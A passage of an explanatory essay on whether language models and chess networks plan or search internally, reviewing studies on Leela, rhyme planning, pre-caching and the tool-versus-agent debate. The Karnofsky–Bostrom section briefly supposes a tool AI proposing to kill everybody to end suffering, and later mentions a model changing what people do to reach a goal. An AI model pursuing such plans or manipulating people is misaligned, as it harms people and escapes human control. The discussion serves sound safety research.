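Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. One harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and another also takes 25% off any bill over $10. Accuracy fell faster with each added clause. A constant chance of error per step would produce the opposite pattern, with each further step reducing accuracy slightly less than the one before. But they acknowledge that a clause isn't the same as a step.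 The discount requires a comparison as well as a percentage, so the later clauses may simply be harder.

The most revealing questions contain an irrelevant detail. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Models also tended to multiply whenever a question mentioned a discount. Accuracy fell on questions with irrelevant details for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. It often stayed low even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail.

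This is how a narrow rule triggered by a surface pattern would look in a written solution. The model applies the wrong operation but does the arithmetic correctly, so writing more steps would not necessarily help.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists irrelevant information as a cause of reasoning failures, but it cites a 2023 study, which is not evidence about current systems. Ni's tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more recent but did not include distracting details.

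### Puzzles with thousands of moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025) compared models that write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. It used puzzles that can be made gradually larger, for instance by adding disks or blocks.

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, long reasoning gave a growing advantage. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have the same fundamental limitations as the others, but run into them on larger puzzles.

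*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N disks, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, more than many models can handle at once. A model that makes one mistake in 10,000 moves would also solve the ten-disk puzzle 90% of the time but the 15-disk puzzle only 4% of the time, even though it works the same way on both.

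The *Comment* also objects that some puzzles had no solution. In the classic river-crossing puzzle, for example, six couples can't cross in a boat that holds three people. A scoring program that counts failures on such puzzles as mistakes will report a collapse however well the model reasons. Another objection is that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a simple rule determines every move, however long the solution.

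These objections seriously weaken the conclusion about large puzzles, but they don't show that the models would have succeeded with more room to write, and they don't affect the results for small and medium puzzles. The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a program that prints the moves. Such a program would show whether a model knows the procedure, but not whether it can carry it out. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain column addition but added in a different way.

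### What a correct final answer leaves open

Chained steps now reach much further than these puzzles. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

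This result rules out a low limit on what a model can do by chaining steps. It provides little evidence about the mechanism within each step, because a long chain can reach a correct answer whether the individual forward passes run compact algorithms or add up heuristics, as long as the passes are reliable enough or the model catches its mistakes. If the model could run code, a program may also have done some of the computation.

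The written solution doesn't establish how a model reached its answer either. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, Llama 2 worked toward an answer both directly from the question and through the written steps, and the two routes merged in its later layers. This resembles the second route that GPT-4 seems to have for shift 13. Models may also correct a mistake internally without changing the text. When researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, models sometimes changed their answers and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the order.

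Even a faithful chain of thought may depend on familiar examples. Pan and colleagues cite tests on Blocksworld, in which a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Writing out steps helped only when the examples in the prompt closely matched the test problems, and the benefit shrank quickly as the problems became more complex. A general planning procedure should not need such close examples. The tests date from 2024, before most current reasoning models.

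### Search carried out in the text

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. In their written reasoning, the models often try an approach, check it and then try another. For example, a model asked for two whole numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 60 might write that 10 and 7 give 70, which is too large, that 11 and 6 give 66, still too large, and that 12 and 5 give 60.

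Each of these steps could come from heuristics. The model needs a rule for suggesting a first pair, a memorised product, a comparison, and a rule that moves the numbers further apart when the product is too large. Together, the steps generate candidates, evaluate them and choose one, so the system as a whole is searching even though no single step is a search. The text serves as its memory, so if a line of reasoning fails, the model can return to an earlier choice that is still in the text.

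A long enough chain of thought can in principle carry out any search, but trying everything soon becomes impractical, since 40 yes-or-no choices allow about a trillion combinations. Search in text therefore depends on good heuristics for what to try first, though it can succeed even when those heuristics are often wrong. If each proposal has an independent 10% chance of being right and the model can reliably recognise a correct one, 22 attempts are enough to succeed 90% of the time.

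The benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on how well the model checks its proposals. Suppose it always accepts a correct proposal but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. With as many attempts as it needs, it ends up with the right answer about 92% of the time. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, this falls to 53%. More attempts also don't help if the model never proposes the right answer.

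Text that looks like a search may also have little influence on the result. A model can write "let me check" because such phrases are common in worked solutions, and then keep its answer whatever the check shows. Researchers could test this by changing "too large" to "too small" in the example. A model that uses its check should then move the next pair of numbers closer together.

Searching for two numbers isn't goal-directed in the sense used so far, because the model only compares candidates with a condition in the question, as the crossword solver does. A model repairing a failing program would be doing goal-directed search if it wrote down what each possible change would do and chose the one most likely to make the program work. Each forward pass could still be a bag of heuristics, so finding heuristics inside the network doesn't rule out goal-directed search in a model that can write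 out its steps.

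## Look-ahead and planning found inside networks

When a model tries out answers in its written reasoning, the search is visible. A plan inside the network is harder to find, and hard to distinguish from the stored result of earlier planning. For example, two chess players might make the same sacrifice, one after working through the replies and the other because a book recommends it, but only the first is clearly planning.

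In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge calls these two approaches direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out an answer for each new situation x when it arises:

answer(x) = the option a with the highest value V(x, a)

Most chess engines do this by following many possible sequences of moves and comparing where they lead. An amortised optimiser learns from problems that somebody has already solved. Training finds weights θ that minimise

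loss(f_θ(x₁), a₁) + loss(f_θ(x₂), a₂) + … + loss(f_θ(xₙ), aₙ)

where each xᵢ is a problem and aᵢ its solution. After that, the answer to a new problem is simply f_θ(x). Collecting the solutions is expensive, but each new answer costs only one pass through the network.

A direct optimiser finds the best answer if it has unlimited computing time, but an amortised one can only make the best guess its training data support, and may fail on problems unlike those it has seen. Many systems combine the two. For example, the Go program AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to choose a move.

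Training a language model is amortised optimisation, since it fits a function to existing text. But that function could contain a direct optimiser if search is the best way to predict some of the text. Millidge thinks a powerful direct optimiser would be hard to fit into a single forward pass, because search needs many repeated steps and the network has a fixed number of layers. A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this too confident, since nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs.

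Good play alone can't show which kind of computation a network uses. Finding that the network represents a future move, and that changing this representation changes its present move, is more informative. If the network also represents several possible futures and chooses a move based on how each turns out, it is doing something close to search. Another test would be to change the rules. A search program can play a new chess variant as soon as somebody edits its rules, while a network with stored evaluations would keep evaluating positions by the old rules.

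### Chess learned from a search engine's answers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network can learn. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years at 50 milliseconds each.

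They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network takes a position and one legal move, and outputs probabilities for 128 ranges of winning chances, such as 50 to 51%. To choose a move, an ordinary program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. This is a search by the definition used so far, because it compares candidates, but it never examines the moves that could follow each candidate.

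The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The table compares it with other players.

| Player | Explores future moves at run time | Puzzles solved | Lichess rating against programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 88.6% | 2224 |
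| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search simulations | Yes | 99.6% | 2620 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 99.8% | 2713 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 66.5% | 1755 |

The gap between the two ratings may have several causes. People often resign lost games while programs play on, ratings may be calibrated differently for people and programs, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

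Memorised positions can't explain the result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm, but their evidence shows only that the network approximates Stockfish's answers. A large collection of heuristics might also do this, and Ruoss and colleagues did not look inside the network to check.

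If each group of layers extended the network's search further, deeper networks should play better. In smaller test models of equal size, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, but fell back to 79.5% with 32. So some depth helps, but adding layers does not steadily improve accuracy.

One failure, typical of stored evaluations, is that in a winning position the network may rate several moves at nearly 100% and switch between ways of winning without completing any. In one game, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Each move was good, but nothing connected it to the next. As a workaround, when the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the researchers had the program play whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. The online ratings therefore include a little search in won positions. The network also doesn't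 receive the game's history, so it needed a separate fix to avoid draws by repetition.

This is strong evidence that a network can play very good chess without an explicit search at run time. It doesn't show that such skill can develop without search, because Stockfish used search to produce every training label, and training stored some of the results in the network's weights. The network also remained weaker than Stockfish.

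### The third move in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network of similar strength. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search, but they studied only the policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own token position, so researchers can examine what the network stores at each square.

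The training labels again came from search. The network learned to match the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela.

From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers selected about 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker one does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to output the knight move, but if it looks ahead, information about the rook move should already affect that choice.

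The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

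They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Removing the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

A simple probe found the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

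A stored pattern might explain part of this. If the network recognises a familiar combination of a knight sacrifice and a rook checkmate, the rook's square could matter without the network computing any future moves. Another experiment counts against this simple explanation. Leela has heads that follow how a particular piece moves, including 29 for rooks. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading information at the third move's square, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

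This meets the definition of planning, because the network represents a later move first, and that move shapes the earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues don't have a full description of the mechanism, and they chose difficult puzzles that had a single best line and that the network had solved. They don't say how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines.

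### Two lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested that comparison on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line.

Some of this is automatic because the probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering the score of one first move makes the other more likely. But the result also requires each first move's score to depend on what would follow it. The network seems to evaluate both lines in parallel and then favour the higher-scoring one, which is a small search by the definition used so far. Neither study shows the network coming up with a new candidate after an earlier one fails, as a tree search can.

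Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead. A probe could detect the seventh move in a sequence better than chance, though not reliably. The head in layer 12 responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they occur in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, as one would expect of a reusable procedure. But the head matters much more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head is more active when it doesn't, which looks more like a set of specialised rules. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

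### When look-ahead loses to a preference for safety

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They adapted the logit lens to read the network's top-ranked move after each layer. In one puzzle, this move was a capture in the early layers, a check at layer 9, and the correct knight sacrifice only in the final output.

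In 8,648 other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The patching, ablation and probing results were similar to those in the solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker, so look-ahead did not seem to have failed. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first just before the last MLP.

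The moves that replaced the correct ones were mostly quiet and safe, whereas 87.3% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. To test whether a preference for safety caused these replacements, the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

That figure overstates the evidence that the push restored lost solutions. A push towards aggressive moves should help on puzzles full of sacrifices, even if the network never found the answer. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved and 62.4% of those that a middle layer had solved but the final output got wrong. The gap between these rates is better evidence that look-ahead contributed something.

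When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the failed puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training labels did not cause the failures. Safe moves are usually good, and the network seems to have applied that rule to puzzles where it didn't hold.

In this network, therefore, look-ahead and simpler heuristics both add to a move's score, and the heuristics can outweigh the look-ahead. From the outside, the network resembles a bag of heuristics in which one component does more than match patterns.

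### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme when it reaches the last word, or it could choose that word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise. They studied it with the same feature-based method they had applied to addition and to the capital of Texas.

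In the main example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a feature for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only when they did this at the line break. Later tokens can access the activations at the line break through attention, so the plan can persist across several forward passes without appearing in the text.

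The planned word also affects the words before it. The "rabbit" features activate other features that favour comparisons, which helps to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead produced a transition that suited "habit".

They then planted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the planted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" planted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

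The 70% measures how strongly a planted word controls the line, but doesn't show how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the features.

Claude 3.5 Haiku plans in these poems, by the definition used so far, because it selects the last word early and uses it to shape the others. The evidence for search is weaker. Two candidates are active together, but stored associations between sounds and words could activate both, and the stronger one could be selected without the model estimating how well either would fit the line. Researchers could test for search by adapting Cruz's approach: make "rabbit" harder to fit into a sensible line, without changing the rhyme, and check whether the model switches to "habit" before it starts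 writing.

### Rhymes in open models

Later studies looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models. Information about a rhyme at the line break is not enough to show planning, since the model may just be storing the sound of the previous line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats a representation as compatible with planning if a probe can read the coming rhyme much better at that position than elsewhere. A causally active planning site must meet a stricter test, in which replacing its activations with those from a poem with another rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

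*What's the plan?* (2026) separates planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a suitable rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, that rhyme influences the words in the middle of the second line so that they lead up to it. The study used 1,050 lines of verse from 10 rhyme groups, plus 500 questions with 20 intended answers. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describes circuits similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

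*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the forward part of planning when Alibaba's Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, changing the rhyme features changed the rhyme at the end of the line.

To test for backward planning, the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, kept the words it wrote, and then let it finish the line without steering. If those words had prepared for the new rhyme, they should have made it more likely, but the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The study notes that this figure is inflated because it used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. The test is also demanding, since the first line still calls for the original rhyme.

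If the middle of the line really doesn't depend on the last word, these Qwen-3 models store what to rhyme with but don't plan in the full sense. The two studies reach different conclusions about backward planning, and it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the models or the tests.

### Preparing for later tokens

Poems are a special case because the rhyme tells the model something about a word several steps ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* whether models prepare for later tokens in general. Researchers could already partly predict later tokens from the activations at an earlier one, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever the model computes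 for the next token also happens to help with later ones.

Ordinary training can produce pre-caching although the model only ever predicts one token at a time. Later positions read the activations of earlier ones, so an error at position j also adjusts the computation at every earlier position i:

adjustment at position i = effect on the loss at i + effects on the losses at i + 1, i + 2, …

Wu and colleagues removed every term after the first, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier activations, but training never rewards it for preparing them for later tokens. The myopia gap, which is the difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one, measures how much this preparation, called pre-caching, helps.

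They first built a task that is very hard without preparation. Each position receives a random number x and a switch z, which is 0 or 1, and the network has to output

y = z × [sin(10x₋₁) + sin(10x₋₂) + … + sin(10x₋₁₀)] + (1 − z) × x

where x₋₁ is the previous number, x₋₂ the one before it, and so on. Calculating ten sines at once is difficult for a network with two layers. It is much easier to calculate one at each position and store it, although that sine never helps with the answer at its own position. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network was storing the sines.

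Real text gave a different result. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch and measured their average loss, where lower is better. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. In this small model, most of what later tokens use comes from breadcrumbs.

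The gap grew with model size across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had gone through ordinary training before the experiment, so some of their gap may come from myopic training disrupting what they had learned. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long plans.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Google's Gemma 2. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features it used. Features that had developed through pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that help directly with the next token.

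How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared transformers trained on text from an artificial grammar with others trained to find paths. The researchers compressed the activations before each output into a short code and measured how much information it shared with later tokens. For the grammar, the code mostly reflected the next few tokens. For longer paths, it contained a comparatively large amount of information about more distant ones, though these measurements show only correlation.

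These averages are compatible with the rhyme results. Most words in ordinary text don't depend on a decision several words ahead, so preparing for later words does little to improve a model's predictions. The end of a line in a poem is one of the few places where preparation clearly helps, and such cases would hardly change an average over millions of tokens.

### What the plans are for

If Leela compares two lines of play by whether they lead to checkmate, it does a limited form of goal-directed search, because it evaluates moves by their eventual outcome. But the experiments don't establish that it represents checkmate as a goal and uses that goal to evaluate every line. Learned scores for promising positions could produce the same comparisons.

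In Claude 3.5 Haiku, planning produces a line that rhymes and makes sense. The planned word is part of the model's own text, and none of the studies of rhyme tested whether a model chooses words for their effect on anything outside that text, such as what a reader will do next. To find that kind of goal, researchers would have to show that the model represents the reader's response and that changing this representation changes what the model writes.

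Behaviour is a poor guide to what such a test would find. The reader who called Millidge too confident also argued that language models imitate goal-seeking people so well that they probably do something close to search inside a forward pass. Someone replied that training on so much text could instead have given them heuristics that together produce goal-directed behaviour. The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations shows why this dispute is hard to settle from behaviour alone. Its moves look like the product of long calculation, but its developers describe it as playing without explicit search. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in architecture and strength, and may also have learned to look ahead internally.

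## Whether superhuman prediction needs goal-directed search

People argued about whether a very capable AI must pursue goals long before anyone could look for plans inside one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of future AI, for assuming that a very capable AI would be an agent. He thought a "tool AI" was possible and would be much safer.

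Karnofsky's tool and agent both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays it with its likely results and leaves the decision to a person. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but has no reason to trick anybody into taking it.

This tool still searches, and its search is goal-directed by the definition used so far, because it compares routes by how well they would get the user to a destination. The only thing it does not do is act on the plan. The argument from heuristics goes further, because it implies that a system could give excellent answers without comparing any plans.

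Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had earlier claimed that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think". In the part of his critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky criticized this claim as vague and said it ignored how ordinary software works.

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 with a more concrete example, the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a computer algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions by ordinary human planning, so people had to invent a better method. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that improved on their work would have to do original research in computer science and write its own code. Such an AI would have to search through possible methods as well as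 possible moves.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that dangerous "creative" plans appear once a tool AI's cognitive abilities are high enough. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and lists killing everybody as one plan and curing all diseases as another.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a highly intelligent tool would contain its own search processes and planners. It also argues that the best agent must be at least as intelligent as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. This gives developers a reason to build agents, but it doesn't show that a good answer requires an agent. The essay also uses "action" broadly enough to include selecting which parts of the input to process. Attention heads do this in every transformer, so Othello-GPT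 would already count as an agent to some degree.

### The argument from heuristics

Someone who thinks that narrow rules are enough could argue as follows:

1. On the tasks that researchers have taken apart, language models find their answers by combining heuristics.
2. More and better heuristics improve prediction, and the improvement can continue past the human level.
3. Nothing in these heuristics represents a goal.
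4. A system can therefore predict text better than people do without goal-directed search.

The conclusion is only about what is possible. Even if a large enough bag of heuristics could achieve superhuman prediction, training might still produce search because search takes fewer neurons to reach the same accuracy. Predicting what future models will contain requires a stronger conclusion, and therefore stronger premises.

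The premise that models work by combining heuristics is also less secure than it looks. Heuristics describe Othello-GPT well, but GPT-J adds with shared periodic features, Claude 3.5 Haiku can look up the capital of whichever state its features represent, and Leela's chess network seems to compare two lines of play. A definition of "combining heuristics" broad enough to include all of these would include almost anything.

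Three-digit subtraction, listing legal moves and recalling a capital city don't require search, so studies of these tasks were very unlikely to find it, even in models capable of it.

### Do more heuristics always help?

habryka and dxu, in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, discuss where heuristics stop being enough. They are two members of an online forum, and their dialogue is an exchange of arguments without experiments. At one extreme is tic-tac-toe, which a player can play perfectly with fixed rules and no search. There are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with crosses, noughts and blanks, so even a complete table of replies would be small.

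The same count for the board game Go, with 361 points, is about 10¹⁷². No network can have a rule for each position, so every rule has to cover a huge number of positions, some of which will be exceptions. In such environments, dxu expects heuristics to do worse than search, unless the search needs too much computation. The best practical method then combines the two, using heuristics to evaluate intermediate positions and search to connect them.

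According to dxu, a system has a goal representation when describing the desired outcome is easier than listing the constraints on every path to it. This definition explains why training might produce a goal. If each step offers 10 options, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans. The description "checkmate" stays the same length as plans get longer, while the number of rules about which plans are acceptable grows.

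Guesses about where the crossover comes have fared poorly. habryka admits that five years earlier he would have placed it long before International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but models that mostly choose one token at a time were already getting close to solving them. Models have since gone well beyond that level, but usually by writing out long reasoning, so their success is poor evidence of how far heuristics can go within one forward pass.

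A model can also fail at a game for reasons other than a lack of search. In 2023, one user reported that GPT-4 could discuss tic-tac-toe strategy but lost almost every game, even when told to reason carefully. Fixed rules are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, so a lack of search can't explain these losses. GPT-4 either had no suitable rules or failed to apply them to the board. The report is also only one person's experience with a model that developers have long since replaced.

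For some text, more heuristics don't help. Suppose a document gives the SHA-256 hash of a random eight-digit password and then the password itself. SHA-256 is designed so that its output contains no usable hint about its input. The only known way to recover the password is to try up to 100 million candidates until one produces the right hash. A model that has learned every pattern in its training text can still only guess the password.

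This example comes from an online debate about whether language models have to become agents. The person who raised it pointed out that a human could find the password by running a program, or by paying him five dollars to reveal it. His opponent replied that a language model has to output the next token immediately, so it can't do either. The first person took this to mean that such models alone will never reach human level.

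They can both be right. The password example shows a limit on what heuristics can predict, but neither a single forward pass nor a person without a computer can try 100 million candidates. A model can therefore predict better than unaided people while failing on every password. Of the two ways to succeed, trying candidates is search, but only paying the author is goal-directed, because it requires a plan to change what somebody does.

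### Two meanings of "superhuman prediction"

One way to measure prediction is to average over all the tokens in a large sample of text:

average loss = −[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N] / N

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. habryka and dxu assume, without giving measurements, that GPT-4 was already vastly better than any person at predicting the next token. The claim is plausible. Much of the task is knowing names, set phrases and how often people use each word, and a model is trained on far more text than anyone could read. People also rarely practise assigning probabilities to 100,000 possible tokens.

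A model could predict text better than any person on average and still fail at every rare, difficult token, because these tokens barely affect the average. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a hard piece of reasoning. A model that can't do the reasoning gives the right token a probability of 0.1%, and one that can gives it 90%. The difference in loss on that token is log(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8, but it changes the average by only 0.00068. The small GPT-2 models that Wu and colleagues trained had an average loss of 3.28, so the change is about 0.02% of their loss.

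If "superhuman prediction" means a better average, it has probably existed for years, and heuristics may well account for most of it. The hard tokens matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the errors that a model can still avoid. (Some errors are unavoidable, since a writer could often have chosen a different word.)

Superhuman prediction is more demanding when the text records somebody's difficult thinking. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that language models are predictors, not imitators, and that predicting is harder. He gives the example of someone making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This is easy for the speaker, since any nonsense will do, but a mind that could hear the first three words and give "mongo" a 20% chance would have to understand a great deal about the speaker. Language models are trained to make this kind of prediction, so the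 intelligence their task can require is not limited to that of the people who wrote the text.

This argument shows that perfect prediction would require far more than human ability, though one sympathetic writer who quotes it adds that current methods may never come close to perfect prediction. The argument doesn't show how a good predictor would work, or that it would need search. A model might give "mongo" a high probability because it has learned which syllables people tend to invent, without simulating anybody's thoughts.

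Whether predicting a text requires search can depend on the order of its words. A model has to multiply to complete "83 × 97 =" with 8,051, but if the same fact is written with "8,051 =" first, the model has to find the two factors, which calls for something like trying out divisors. Similarly, a proof may introduce a strange formula whose purpose becomes clear a page later. The mathematician may have found the formula after weeks of failed attempts that don't appear in the text.

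habryka makes a related point about the time that passes between one word and the next. A writer may think for days or look something up on the internet before continuing, and the model never sees the writer's mental states. In pre-training, it gets one forward pass for the same word. If a model did predict such words reliably, it would have to do more in a pass than the writer did in a few seconds. But it may simply predict them badly.

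Researchers could test this kind of prediction with discoveries made after a model's training text ended. Otherwise the training text might contain the result, and a memorised fact would look like a discovery. They would also have to choose results that experts could not guess from existing trends, because one would expect heuristics to make good guesses from trends.

### Text that was written by a searcher

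Stockfish and a mathematician both find answers by searching. A predictor that matches their answers on new problems has to compute those answers, and if no other method requires less computation than search, the predictor has to search too. This is the best objection to the argument from heuristics. It assumes only that training rewards correct predictions and that the network has enough capacity to learn to make them, not that the network has goals.

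In one thought experiment, dxu imagines a language model trained on text written by a superintelligence, and argues that the model would almost certainly need to reason in a search-like way within a single pass to have any chance of imitating the author. habryka agrees, and thinks the model would become superintelligent internally long before it wrote as well as the author. dxu then asks whether a model trained on human text should likewise reach human-level intelligence internally before it writes like a human. habryka answers that it would become vastly superhuman at many particular things, such as remembering facts.

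Chess offers something closer to evidence. AlphaZero's network only proposes the next move, but its training targets come from a tree search that examines 800 positions. dxu therefore expects the network to look beyond the next move internally. Leela's network, which was trained similarly, does seem to look ahead, but it sometimes finds a correct sacrifice and then discards it. A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations reached grandmaster level against people but remained weaker than Stockfish. Training on a search program's output may thus produce some look-ahead without reproducing the search, and that can be enough to beat most people.

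This argument depends mainly on the condition that no other method requires less computation. The condition is credible for passwords and for factoring very large numbers, where cryptographers have looked for shortcuts for decades. Nobody knows whether it holds for ordinary text. An author may spend months planning a detective novel, yet a reader who knows the genre can often guess the murderer without repeating that planning.

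Some critics would also point to mistakes that heuristics make and a procedure would avoid. For example, a model that weighs numbers and units separately gets the comparison between 110 cm and 1.2 m wrong. Converting both lengths to the same unit fixes this mistake and requires neither search nor a goal. Such errors are evidence that prediction would benefit from algorithms, but an algorithm for multiplication, like a rule about even numbers, does not pursue an outcome.

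Failures at combining several steps are more relevant, because search also needs many steps. When a model knows four facts but can't chain them in one forward pass, heuristics may no longer be enough, but the obstacle seems to be that the model has a fixed number of layers and its later layers lack some of the facts. These limits would hinder a search at least as much. Millidge and habryka both doubt that a forward pass can contain a general search. The failures therefore suggest that difficult prediction needs more serial computation, but they also make it less likely that the missing computation happens inside a single pass.

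A network can still perform a search that is shallow and wide. To factor 8,051, it could test all 24 primes below 90 at the same time, since at least one factor must be among them. One group of neurons would respond to multiples of 83, another to multiples of 79, and a later layer would select the test that succeeded. This is a search, but someone examining the neurons one by one would find a collection of modulo heuristics. For a 200-digit number, there would be far too many primes to test.

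### Does a search inside the model need a goal of its own?

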